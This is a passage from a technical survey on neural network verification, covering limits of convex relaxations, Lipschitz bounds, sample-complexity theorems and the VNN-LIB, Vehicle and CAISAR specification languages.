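| Triangle | Two or more | No | No | No |

The function max(x, y) is enough to prove the last row. Any finite network that computes it divides the plane into finitely many regions, so some small square on the line x = y has every unit either keeping its state or switching exactly on that line. Inside this square, a sum of a constant, two linear terms and a multiple of ReLU(x − y) can replace the network without loosening the triangle bounds. The only such sum that equals max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y), and its upper bound is too high by half the side of the square.

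This failure is surprising because max(x, y) is convex and monotone, and a single run of the network gives the exact maximum of a monotone function over a box. But the theorem rules out only zero error on every box. It does not contradict interval universal approximation, because a larger network can confine the problem to smaller squares, where an error of half the side is negligible.

### Bounding several units together

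*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* tightens the relaxation of a single unit by using all the unit's inputs, not only their weighted sum z. A fast verifier based on this idea outperformed the best possible method within the 2019 barrier. Multi-neuron relaxations instead bound several units of a layer jointly.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* how such methods bound max(x, y). A verifier that handles x and y together can use the inequality ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which holds because neither input exceeds 1. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1 on max(x, y), whereas the triangle relaxation gives 1.5. The same argument applies at each comparison in the deeper network, so the bound remains 1 for any number of inputs.

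Multi-neuron relaxations still fail on other networks. An example by Mao and colleagues has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with the units

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The pair (u₁, u₂) can equal (2, 0) or (0, 2), but not (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A method that relaxes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0.5, however many units it considers jointly. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large.

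Treating several layers together does not remove the problem. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of layers treated together connects the network's two halves. This defeats any method that treats a fixed fraction of the layers together, if that fraction is less than 100%. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh. The proofs are also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

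This theorem shows that convex relaxation alone cannot be complete, however long it runs, unless it uses the convex hull of the whole network. NP-completeness, by contrast, does not rule out a complete method that is slow.

Extra neurons can restore exact bounds, but the construction is circular because it clips the network's output to its true minimum and maximum, which the verifier was supposed to find. Mao and colleagues contrast this result with the impossibility theorem for the triangle relaxation, but the two theorems have different requirements. The bounds on the clipped network must be exact on one chosen input set, whereas the triangle theorem requires exact bounds on every box. On one chosen box, clipping makes even plain interval bounds exact. The function max(x, y) gives a fairer comparison, because a relaxation that treats the whole layer jointly is exact for its one-layer network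 on every box.

Splitting the input into pieces removes the barrier and doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. For max(x, y), one split along x = y leaves a linear function on each side. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on any piece of the input that remains convex through every layer. In the worst case, this relaxation needs no more pieces than a single-unit relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer.

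This count does not directly predict running time, because each joint relaxation takes more computation and the proof assumes that the verifier keeps splitting until its bounds are certain to be exact. A practical verifier can stop as soon as the bounds prove the property. Splitting also brings back the exponential number of cases that relaxations were meant to avoid.

### Why training may miss a verifiable network

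Baader, Mirman and Vechev state a practical consequence of the interval theorem. For any trained network with satisfactory accuracy, there is another network that is practically as accurate, and intervals can prove almost everything about it that a complete verifier could prove about the original. If training does not find this second network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimizer failed. The theorem does not determine which, and it provides no training method.

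Certified training tries to find such networks by minimizing an upper bound on the worst error within distance ε of each example. Baader, Müller and colleagues report that intervals, the loosest relaxation, had consistently given better results than tighter relaxations, which one would expect to work better. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and co-authors that effective optimization depends on how continuously and how sensitively the bound responds to changes in the weights, and that only intervals behave well in both respects. However, training with intervals restricts the weights so strongly that it reduces ordinary accuracy.

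Tighter relaxations may still have an advantage in training, because they give exact bounds for more of the networks that represent a given function. For example, a network can represent a convex function of one variable with a flat stretch and ten changes of slope by using a ReLU for each change. Each ReLU can switch on to the left or to the right, which gives 1,024 combinations. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all of them, but CROWN with its lower slope fixed at zero does so for only one. Baader, Müller and colleagues hypothesize that training with tighter relaxations could therefore yield better networks if someone solved the optimization problems. However, their theorem on max(x, y) limits what any single-unit relaxation could achieve.

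A theory of networks that are both trainable and verifiable would have to show that networks of practical size are enough for the tasks people care about. Since Wang and colleagues rule out a construction that is efficient for every function, the theory would have to identify a property of real tasks that makes the construction easier. Soltanalian's result means that randomness in the weights is not enough by itself. The theory would also have to prove that some training procedure reaches a verifiable network from a realistic amount of data, and determine how much accuracy any verifiable network of a given size must lose. Without that figure, an engineer whose certified network performs poorly cannot tell whether a better optimizer would help.

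## Theorems on functions of many variables: what samples and smoothness can guarantee

Verifiers work through a network's weights unit by unit. Another approach runs the network on a limited number of inputs, then uses a general fact about the function, such as how steep it can be, to extend the results to all other inputs. Training also requires extending from a limited set of inputs to the rest, because the right answers are available only for the training examples.

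### Covering the inputs with samples

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than L times r. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere on its graph. Suppose f is 1-Lipschitz, each of its d input coordinates lies between 0 and 1, and distance means the largest change in any one coordinate. Dividing each coordinate's range into ten equal parts cuts the set of inputs into 10ᵈ cubes. Every input is within 0.05 of the centre of its cube, so evaluating f at all the centres gives its value everywhere to within 0.05.

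Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires at least 10ᵈ samples, however they are chosen. The inputs within 0.05 of a sample form a cube of volume 0.1ᵈ, so fewer than 10ᵈ samples leave some input y uncovered. The distance r from y to the nearest sample is then more than 0.05. A function that equals r at y, falls with slope 1 to zero at distance r, and stays zero beyond that is zero at every sample, and so is its negative. The two functions therefore have the same sample values, but no single estimate at y is within 0.05 of both r and −r.

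An L-Lipschitz function of d inputs, whose slope is at most L, needs (10L)ᵈ samples. With L = 1, the five inputs of ACAS Xu require 100,000 samples, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, requires 10³⁰⁷². If the ACAS Xu networks had slopes of up to 100, they would require 10¹⁵ samples.

Local robustness is much easier to guarantee, because it limits only how much the output changes and doesn't require the output to be correct. If the top class's score exceeds every other class's score by a margin m, and the difference between any two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then the predicted class stays the same within a distance m/L of the input. Running the network once on that input gives m, so only L remains to be found.

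### The steepest slope of a network

A simple upper bound on L is the product of the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. This bound holds because a ReLU never increases a distance. For the earlier network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, each of the two matrices stretches a vector by at most √2, so the bound is 2, but the slope is never steeper than 1. Like the interval bounds, the product doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never active at the same time.

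Calculating the Lipschitz constant exactly requires considering which units are on. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that this calculation is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Finding the combination of units with the steepest slope can amount to maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. They also proposed SeqLip, a tighter bound that considers the on and off states between one pair of neighbouring layers at a time. For the |x| network, SeqLip gives the exact constant, 1.

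The bounds were compared on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With only two inputs, a search over a fine grid can find the steepest slope almost exactly.

| Layers | Product of stretch factors | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product is five times too large with four layers and more than a thousand times too large with ten, because the errors of successive layers multiply. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product is 3.62 × 10⁷. If the winning score leads by 10 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees the predicted class only within a distance of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Changing one pixel's brightness by a single step, 1/255, moves the image about 20,000 times as far. Scaman and Virmaux used an approximate version of SeqLip for AlexNet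 and got a figure about six times smaller than the product, but they leave open how far either figure is from the true value.

Froese and colleagues show that even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. This is a worst-case result, and small trained networks can still be manageable. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports convex optimization bounds that nearly equal the true constant on digit classifiers. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) finds the exact constant on a chosen region by mixed-integer programming, which combines linear constraints with on-off choices. This search can grow exponentially, as it can in similar complete verifiers.

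Engineers can also avoid estimating the Lipschitz constant by training the network so that every layer's stretch factor stays at or below 1. The product of these factors is then at most 1, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. This gives a local robustness guarantee around any input, but proving that the network is accurate everywhere still takes 10ᵈ samples.

### Function classes meant for many inputs

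Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality, and they have looked for classes of functions that avoid it. Andrew Barron introduced the best-known one in the early 1990s. Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, defines a Barron function as a combination of waves,

f(x) = ∫ F(ξ) e^(2πi⟨x,ξ⟩) dξ, with C = ∫ |F(ξ)| (1 + |ξ|) dξ finite.

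Here ξ gives the direction and frequency of a wave, and F(ξ) gives its strength. C is the sum of these strengths, with higher-frequency waves weighted more heavily.

Barron proved that for every n, some network with one hidden layer of n units approximates f with an error of at most a constant times C/√n. Halving this bound takes four times as many units, whatever the number of inputs. The proof writes f as an average over infinitely many units and draws n of them at random. The error of the sample average shrinks like 1/√n, as in an opinion poll. Variation spaces generalize this idea to functions that are weighted sums of units, or limits of such sums, with a bounded total of absolute weights.

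Barron's theorem measures error in the L² norm, which is the square root of the mean squared error over all inputs. A network with a small L² error can still have large errors on a small share of inputs. Later theorems cover the uniform norm, which is the largest error at any input. *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) credits Barron with a uniform rate of n^(−1/2) for units that compute a step function, and *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) lists slightly faster uniform rates for networks with ReLU-type units. Small networks that are accurate at every input therefore exist for these functions, but the theorems do not show how to find them from data.

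Voigtlaender determined how well any method, even one that chooses its own sample points, can recover a Barron function of d inputs from m samples. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible L² error shrinks like m^(−1/2 − 1/d), and the best possible uniform error like m^(−1/d). With five inputs, halving the error takes about 2.7 times as many samples in the L² norm and 32 times as many in the uniform norm. With 3,072 inputs, it takes four times as many in the L² norm but about 10⁹²⁵ times as many in the uniform norm.

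A narrow bump shows why the two norms differ so much. A bell-shaped function of height 1 and width 0.1 in each of 3,072 directions has C of about 89. This is a moderate value, since a product of one cosine wave per input, cos(2πx₁)·cos(2πx₂)·…, has C of about 56. A randomly chosen input is typically at a Euclidean distance of about 22 from the bump's centre, and the function's value there is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bump therefore hardly affects the average error, and ordinary samples never reveal it.

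Voigtlaender points out that a fairly short description can specify any function in Barron's class to a given uniform accuracy. In high dimensions, the length of this description grows roughly like the inverse square of the error, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. The difficulty is therefore that values at individual points supply this information very inefficiently, not that the class contains too many functions.

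### The gap between existence and learning

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) study the class of all functions that ReLU networks approximate well in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. A function belongs to the class if, for every n, some network with n nonzero weights is within n^(−α) of it at every input. A large α means that small networks are very accurate.

Roughly n samples are enough to determine a polynomial with n coefficients. For networks with at least three layers, however, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that the uniform error cannot shrink faster than m^(−1/d), however large α is. If the class places no limit on depth, the uniform error cannot be guaranteed to shrink like any negative power of m. In the L² norm, a rate close to m^(−1/2) is possible for large α. They call the difference between the error rate in the number of weights and the rate in the number of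 samples the theory-to-practice gap, and they conclude that deep learning is unsuitable where uniform accuracy matters and nothing else is known about the function.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, give a short proof that also sharpens the L² result. For any N sample points, another point picked at random has probability at least 1/2 of being more than N^(−1/d)/4 away from every sample. With d = 3,072 inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and a trillion samples, this bound is almost 0.25. A small ReLU network can compute a bump around the new point that is zero at every sample. If a coin toss decides whether the bump points up or down, a learning method receives the same data either way and returns the same answer. Its error, averaged over the two outcomes, is at least the height of the bump.

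The same paper extends the argument to neural operators, networks whose input is a function, such as a temperature field. Their inputs have infinitely many dimensions, and the uniform error after n samples cannot be guaranteed to shrink at the rate n^(-r) for any r > 0.

Rates describe what happens as the number of samples grows, and they leave out the constants. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, calculate explicit numbers. They suppose that the unknown function is itself a ReLU network with d inputs, L layers of at most 3d units, and weights between −c and c. To guarantee an error of at most 1/1024 at every input, any method needs at least

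2ᵈ · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For 15 inputs, seven layers and c = 2, this is about 10¹⁶⁰. Even with five inputs, seven layers and weights of at most 1, it is about 8 × 10³⁰.

The second figure is far above the 100,000 of the covering argument. Part of the difference comes from the stricter tolerance, but most comes from the steepness of the networks. A layer of 15 units with weights of 1 can multiply a slope by 15, so the class includes extremely steep networks. Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound with the same exponential form. Stronger limits on the weights reduce the number of samples needed, but it still grows exponentially with d once the required error is small enough.

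These theorems apply to methods that use only the architecture, the limits on the weights and the sampled values. More information about the target can change the result. For example, m samples determine a polynomial of one variable exactly if its degree is below m. A verifier also has more information than a learner, since it can use the weights to calculate where a bump lies. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee at every input based only on test runs and the type of network, but not verification that uses the weights.

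### Stable networks that no algorithm computes

Unlimited samples would not always be enough. *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) proves that accurate and stable networks exist for certain well-behaved problems from scientific computing, where stable means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. In the paper's setting, an algorithm can read its training data to any finite number of digits.

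They proved that for every whole number K above 2, there are problems for which no algorithm, deterministic or randomized, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half. For the same problems, some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but it needs arbitrarily large amounts of training data, while K − 2 digits take only a limited amount. With K = 3, for example, one correct digit takes a limited amount of data, two take arbitrarily large amounts, and three can't be reached with a probability above one half. This happens because two data sets can agree in every digit the algorithm has read so far and still need different networks.

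The result does not cover every problem. According to *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), the same mathematicians proved that an algorithm can compute accurate and stable networks for some useful tasks, such as reconstructing an image from sparse Fourier data, the kind MRI scanners record.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, any training procedure that fixes the architecture in advance produces a ReLU network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. So when an attempt to prove robustness fails, the network may be unstable, and retraining the same architecture may not help.

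### Average error and the worst input

Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. Statistical theory bounds the average error. For example, if all 1.5 million simulated encounters in the early certification work on ACAS Xu had ended safely, one could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about two in a million such encounters end badly. This bound holds only for encounters drawn in the same way as the simulated ones, and it doesn't identify which encounters are dangerous.

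A generalization bound gives a similar guarantee from the training data alone. One version uses the length of the network's description. If a code fixed in advance describes the trained network in K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent training examples,

average error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Suppose a language model has 124 million weights of 16 bits each and is trained on ten million documents, with an error between 0 and 1 on each document. The added term is about 8.3, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it permits any error. If the model can be compressed to a million bits, the term falls to 0.19 and the bound becomes informative. Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2023 to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. Their bounds limit the average error over text from the same source as the training data, so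 a model that satisfies them can still give a disastrous answer to a particular prompt.

Many older bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and average error are close for every network in a class at once. Despite the name, this does not guarantee correct behavior on every input. Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that uniform convergence can fail to explain even average error. In their main example, gradient descent finds a linear classifier with a low average error. But reversing the random noise in each training example produces a second data set, just as probable as the first, that the classifier gets almost entirely wrong. Any bound based on uniform convergence has to allow for such data sets, which makes it nearly vacuous even when it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent finds.

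A small enough average error can guarantee a small error everywhere if the error also changes slowly from one point to the next. If the error is 1-Lipschitz and reaches 0.1 at some point, it is at least 0.05 at every point within 0.05 of it. With d input variables, these points make up at least a fraction 0.05ᵈ of the input space, even if the original point is in a corner. The average error is therefore at least 0.05^(d+1). Ruling out an error of 0.1 in this way would require showing that the average is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ for five input variables and below about 10⁻³⁹⁹⁸ for the small colour image.

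The bad inputs need not be accidental, since under standard cryptographic assumptions a network can contain rare behaviours that no efficient test finds.

### Recent theory of deep networks

Barron's theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) extends variation spaces to fully connected networks of any depth and most common activation functions. The norm of a function in these spaces measures how much weight a network needs to represent it. This norm is bounded by the network's path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Computing the path norm takes little more than one run of the network with every weight replaced by its absolute value.

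For functions with a norm of at most 1, Nakhleh and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class can fit random noise. For ReLU networks with L layers and N samples, it is at most

2C √((L ln 2 + ln(d + 1)) / N),

where C depends on the permitted inputs and first-layer weights. With ten layers, 3,072 inputs and a million samples, this is about 0.008 times C. Depth and input dimension hardly matter, so a million images are plenty to control the average error. The bound grows in proportion to the norm, however, and it would be of little use for a trained network with a norm in the thousands.

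A small norm also limits how fast the function can change. *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) cites a theorem that, in the corresponding space for one hidden layer, a function's Lipschitz constant is at most its norm. Nakhleh and Nowak show that deep ReLU networks with a bounded norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any straight line, whatever their depth. A moderate number of samples along one line can therefore give much information about the function there, but a high-dimensional space has far too many lines to check.

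In fact, their spaces contain functions that samples can easily miss. One example is the pyramid

max(0, a − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x_d − c_d|),

which has height a at the point c and is zero farther away. It needs two hidden layers, and its path norm grows only in proportion to d. For a = 1/2, its base has a volume of 1/d!, so it takes at least d! samples to make sure that no such pyramid lies between them. That is 120 for five inputs and more than 10⁹³⁰⁰ for 3,072. A moderate bound on the norm therefore cannot replace the exponential number of samples.

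The new spaces don't cover the attention layers of language models. Attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so its slope can grow with the size of the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs are unbounded. A slope bound for a transformer therefore has to specify the range of its inputs, and errors still multiply from layer to layer.

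### What a useful theorem would provide

A useful theorem would derive a bound at every input from a property of the trained weights that a program can check quickly. One such property is the path norm P, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and sums the absolute values of these products. In a ReLU network, the slope at any input is the sum of the products over only the paths whose units are all on, so it can't exceed P. Changing each input coordinate by at most r therefore changes the output by at most P·r. But this bound can be loose. For the network that computes |x|, P is 2 while the true slope is at most 1, and the excess can multiply with depth because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative paths from canceling.

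No theorem yet guarantees that the quick bound is close to the steepest slope for the networks people train. Such a theorem might show that a certain training procedure, applied to a certain kind of task, produces networks whose path norm or product of stretch factors is at most twice the steepest slope. The NP-hardness results don't rule this out, because they concern only the worst case.

That would be enough for local robustness. Proving accuracy at every input also requires a way to reduce the number of samples. If the first weight matrix of an image classifier has rank five, which a program can check easily, the output depends on only five combinations of the 3,072 inputs. If these combinations range from 0 to 1 and the rest of the network is 1-Lipschitz, 100,000 runs determine the network's output everywhere to within 0.05. If the correct answer depends on the same five combinations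 and changes no faster, 100,000 labelled examples can establish how far the network's output is from the correct answer at any input.

Trained matrices rarely have exactly such a low rank. A version for matrices that are only close to rank five would have to bound the effect of the neglected directions. That effect is at most their size times the slope of the later layers, so the version would need a tight slope bound for deep networks. It would also need a reason, drawn from knowledge of the task, to believe that the correct answer depends on so few quantities, because the weights only determine what the network does.

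## Languages for writing specifications

Before a verifier can prove a property, the property must be written in a language the verifier accepts. Sometimes nobody knows how to define the property, such as what makes an image a picture of a dog. In other cases the property is clear, but the language can't express it. For example, a braking controller should never brake less hard because the car is going faster. This rule compares two runs of the same network, and until 2026 the standard language could describe only one run.

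### One property in VNN-LIB 1.0

Most verifiers read two files. One contains the network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a common format for trained networks, and the other contains the specification in VNN-LIB. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, give property 1 of ACAS Xu in its original units. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 or less, then the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1,500. In VNN-LIB 1.0, after some lines that declare the variables, the property looks like this:

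```
(assert (>= X_0 0.6))
(assert (<= X_0 0.679857769))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (>= X_2 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_2 0.5))
(assert (>= X_3 0.45))
(assert (<= X_3 0.5))
(assert (>= X_4 -0.5))
(assert (<= X_4 -0.45))
(assert (>= Y_0 3.991125645861615))
```

X_0 is the distance, X_1 and X_2 are the angles, X_3 and X_4 are the speeds, and Y_0 is the score. The numbers differ from those in the original property because the networks use rescaled quantities. To rescale a distance, one subtracts 19,791.091 and divides by 60,261, which turns 55,947.691 into 0.6. The file doesn't record this conversion, so an aviation expert cannot check the property from the file alone.

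The last line is the opposite of the requirement. A solver looks for values that satisfy every line, so the specification writer has to describe a counterexample. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, criticise the language for leaving this negation to the writer. Negating a single inequality is easy, but mistakes are more likely when a property has several parts. A classifier violates local robustness if any wrong class scores at least as high as the right one, so the writer must join the inequalities with "or". Suppose the right class scores 5 and the two wrong classes score 6 and 4. A query that joins the inequalities with "and" would miss this misclassification, because only one wrong class beats the right one.

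### What the first version lacked

VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solvers came to accept incompatible variants of the language. It also had no types, so an author could not specify whether the solver should treat numbers as exact or as rounded to 32 bits. Finally, it had no formal semantics, meaning a definition of the mathematical problem that each file represents. Without one, nobody could prove that a solver or a program that writes VNN-LIB files was correct. ONNX also lacks formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of many image classifiers, in a single sentence with no formula.

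Specifications were also long because each input needed its own bounds. Local robustness can be written in one line of mathematics, but Cordeiro and colleagues count a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a network with 792 inputs.

The language could describe only one run of one network, using linear inequalities. Authors who needed more often moved part of the specification into the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of networks that predict good operating settings for a power grid. The predictions should obey physical constraints that contain sines and cosines, such as the balance between power entering and leaving each junction. The benchmark's designers therefore added a second part to the network that computes how far the prediction violates each constraint, so the specification only has to limit that violation. In another benchmark, the output has to stay close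 to a linear function of the input. Its designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, where the specification can refer to them.

Both workarounds leave the original network intact inside a larger one, but a third benchmark replaces the original. It concerns a database index made of several small networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers had trouble with this selection step, so the designers trained a single larger network to replace the small ones, which means that a proof about the replacement does not cover the original index.

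Roy and colleagues object even to merging networks without changing them, because the verified file then differs from the one that runs. Merging two copies of a network also removes the information that they are copies, so the solver cannot reuse bounds from one for the other.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

The second version had to define precisely what a query means when the network it refers to is stored in a separate file, in a format that has no formal semantics and keeps changing. SMT-LIB, the corresponding language for general-purpose logic solvers, avoids this difficulty because each query contains the whole problem. Including the network in the query would avoid it here too, but users would then verify a translation of the network rather than the file they deploy.

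Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything that a network format must supply. It must supply:

- the types of number it uses, and the set of values that belong to each type;
- a representation of networks and of tensors, which are arrays of numbers in any number of dimensions;
- names for the intermediate results inside a network;
- rules for deciding which inputs and outputs a network has, and whether two networks have the same structure;
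- the mathematical function by which a network computes each named result, and the meaning of operations such as + and ≤ for each type of number.

They define VNN-LIB 2.0 using only the items on this list. If a new ONNX release adds a number type, someone has to update the list for that release, but the specification language stays the same. However, a definition of ONNX is still needed to determine the function that a network computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a safety-related subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. Until such a definition exists, the meaning of a VNN-LIB 2.0 query is only as precise as each solver's interpretation of ONNX.

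A query declares the type and shape of every input and output. A checker can then reject a query that compares a 32-bit floating-point number with an integer, or that refers to the eleventh entry in a list of ten. The choice of number type can also change whether a property holds. Suppose a network adds 100,000,000 to its input and then subtracts 100,000,000 from the result. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic an input between 1 and 2 is too small to change the sum, so the output is 0. For these inputs, the property "the output is above 0.5" is therefore true in exact arithmetic and false for the 32-bit network.

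Many existing verifiers calculate as if arithmetic were exact. Excluding them would have left the standard with few users, so Roy and colleagues added a type called "real". Anyone who writes a specification with this type is explicitly allowing the solver to treat the network as an exact function, and accepts that the result may not hold for the running program.

Under these definitions, once values are chosen for the declared inputs, the networks determine all the outputs, and each assertion is either true or false. A query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant (software that checks definitions and proofs). This shows that the definitions are consistent with one another, and other researchers can use them to prove solvers correct.

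### A property of two runs

The braking rule is an example of monotonicity. Suppose a network has two inputs, speed and distance to an obstacle, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that its output is the braking force. After a line giving the version, the query is:

```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(declare-network brake2
  (equal-to brake)
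  (declare-input X2 float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X2[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (== X[1] X2[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

The "equal-to" line makes both names refer to the same network file. The assertions describe two situations with the same distance. In the second, the car is at least as fast but the network applies weaker braking. If no such pair exists, the network is monotone in speed.

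A related declaration, "isomorphic-to", is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Specification writers can also name a hidden layer and put conditions on its values.

Such a property can still be hard to prove. Suppose the braking network returned the speed unchanged. Interval bound propagation, applied to each copy separately, would give both outputs the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't rule out the first output being larger. A verifier also has to track how the two speeds are related. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of the verifier PyRAT handled the new queries with relaxations that record such relations.

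In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions of the language, so none of them depended on the new features. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. Judging by their names, they cover monotonicity and isomorphic networks for ACAS Xu, a nonlinear cruise control, and a network with several kinds of input. They make up 200 of the competition's 3,618 questions, and their designers have not yet supplied descriptions. Verifiers handled most of the 2.0 files and switched to the older version when they reached a construct they did not support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year. The new format has spread quickly, but there is still little experience with the properties that require it.

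### The embedding gap

People want to specify a system's behaviour in terms of things like metres and pedestrians, but a network's inputs and outputs are lists of rescaled numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting proofs at these two levels the embedding gap. They describe a system as a conventional program s that uses a network f. A function e, the embedding, turns real-world quantities into network inputs, and a function u turns the network's outputs back into real-world quantities. The program therefore uses u∘f∘e.

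Cordeiro and colleagues divide the proof into three steps. The first is to prove a property of the network f. The second is to prove that u∘f∘e behaves correctly in real units for any network f with this property. The third is to prove that the whole system is safe whenever u∘f∘e behaves correctly.

Daggitt and colleagues apply this to a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. A sensor measures the car's sideways position with an error of at most 0.25 metres, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. A network determines how much to change the car's sideways velocity from the last two sensor readings.

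| Level | Property |
|---|---|
| Network f | If x₀ and x₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 16x₀ − 8x₁ + f(x₀, x₁) lies between 2.75 and 5.25 |
| Controller u∘f∘e | If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then 2 × current reading − previous reading + velocity change lies between −1.25 and 1.25 |
| Whole system | The car never leaves the road |

The controller property implies safety. If the car moved sideways as far in the next step as in the last one, it would arrive at twice its current position minus its previous one. Adding the velocity change gives its predicted position, which the controller keeps within 1.25 metres of the centre. Sensor errors can shift this prediction by up to 0.75 metres, because the current reading counts twice, and the wind can move the car by up to 1 metre. The car therefore stays within 3 metres of the centre, the distance to the edge of the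 road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies to the following step. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda for any number of steps.

Simple arithmetic links the network and the controller in this example. The embedding maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, so a reading of 3.25 becomes 0.90625, and replacing each reading by 8x − 4 turns the controller property into the network property. In larger systems, neither neural network verifiers nor proof assistants are well suited to this step. The verifiers are not built to reason about arbitrary conversion code or non-continuous quantities. In a proof assistant, a person would have to write out and handle a formula that can involve tens of thousands of inputs.

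Some conversions also add meaningless inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. A specification can allow only these two values, but each such input doubles the number of cases, so specifications usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof for that range still covers 0 and 1, but the verifier may report a counterexample at a meaningless value such as 0.97.

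### Two languages that work in real units

Without a common language, engineers write the same property three times, once for training, once for the verifier and once for the proof assistant, and must rely on their own judgement to check that the three versions agree. Even definitions of robustness can differ. For example, one version may require every score to change by at most 0.05, while another requires the predicted class to stay the same. If two scores change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the first requirement holds and the second fails.

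In the language Vehicle, the user writes the property once, in metres, together with the embedding. The compiler turns it into a training objective, queries for Marabou (a successor to Reluplex), and Agda code for the proof about the surrounding system. To produce the queries, it replaces each variable in metres with an expression in the network's own inputs and outputs. For the car this gives two queries, one for each way of leaving the permitted range. Vehicle's types can include the size of a tensor, so the compiler can catch many errors before any verifier runs.

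CAISAR extends an existing specification language, WhyML, with networks and data sets. It can pass a property to nine verification tools. When VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express part of a property, CAISAR automatically builds that part into the network, as the designers of the power-grid benchmark did by hand. It handles rescaling the same way, by adding layers that convert feet into the network's inputs, so the ACAS Xu properties can be written in their original units.

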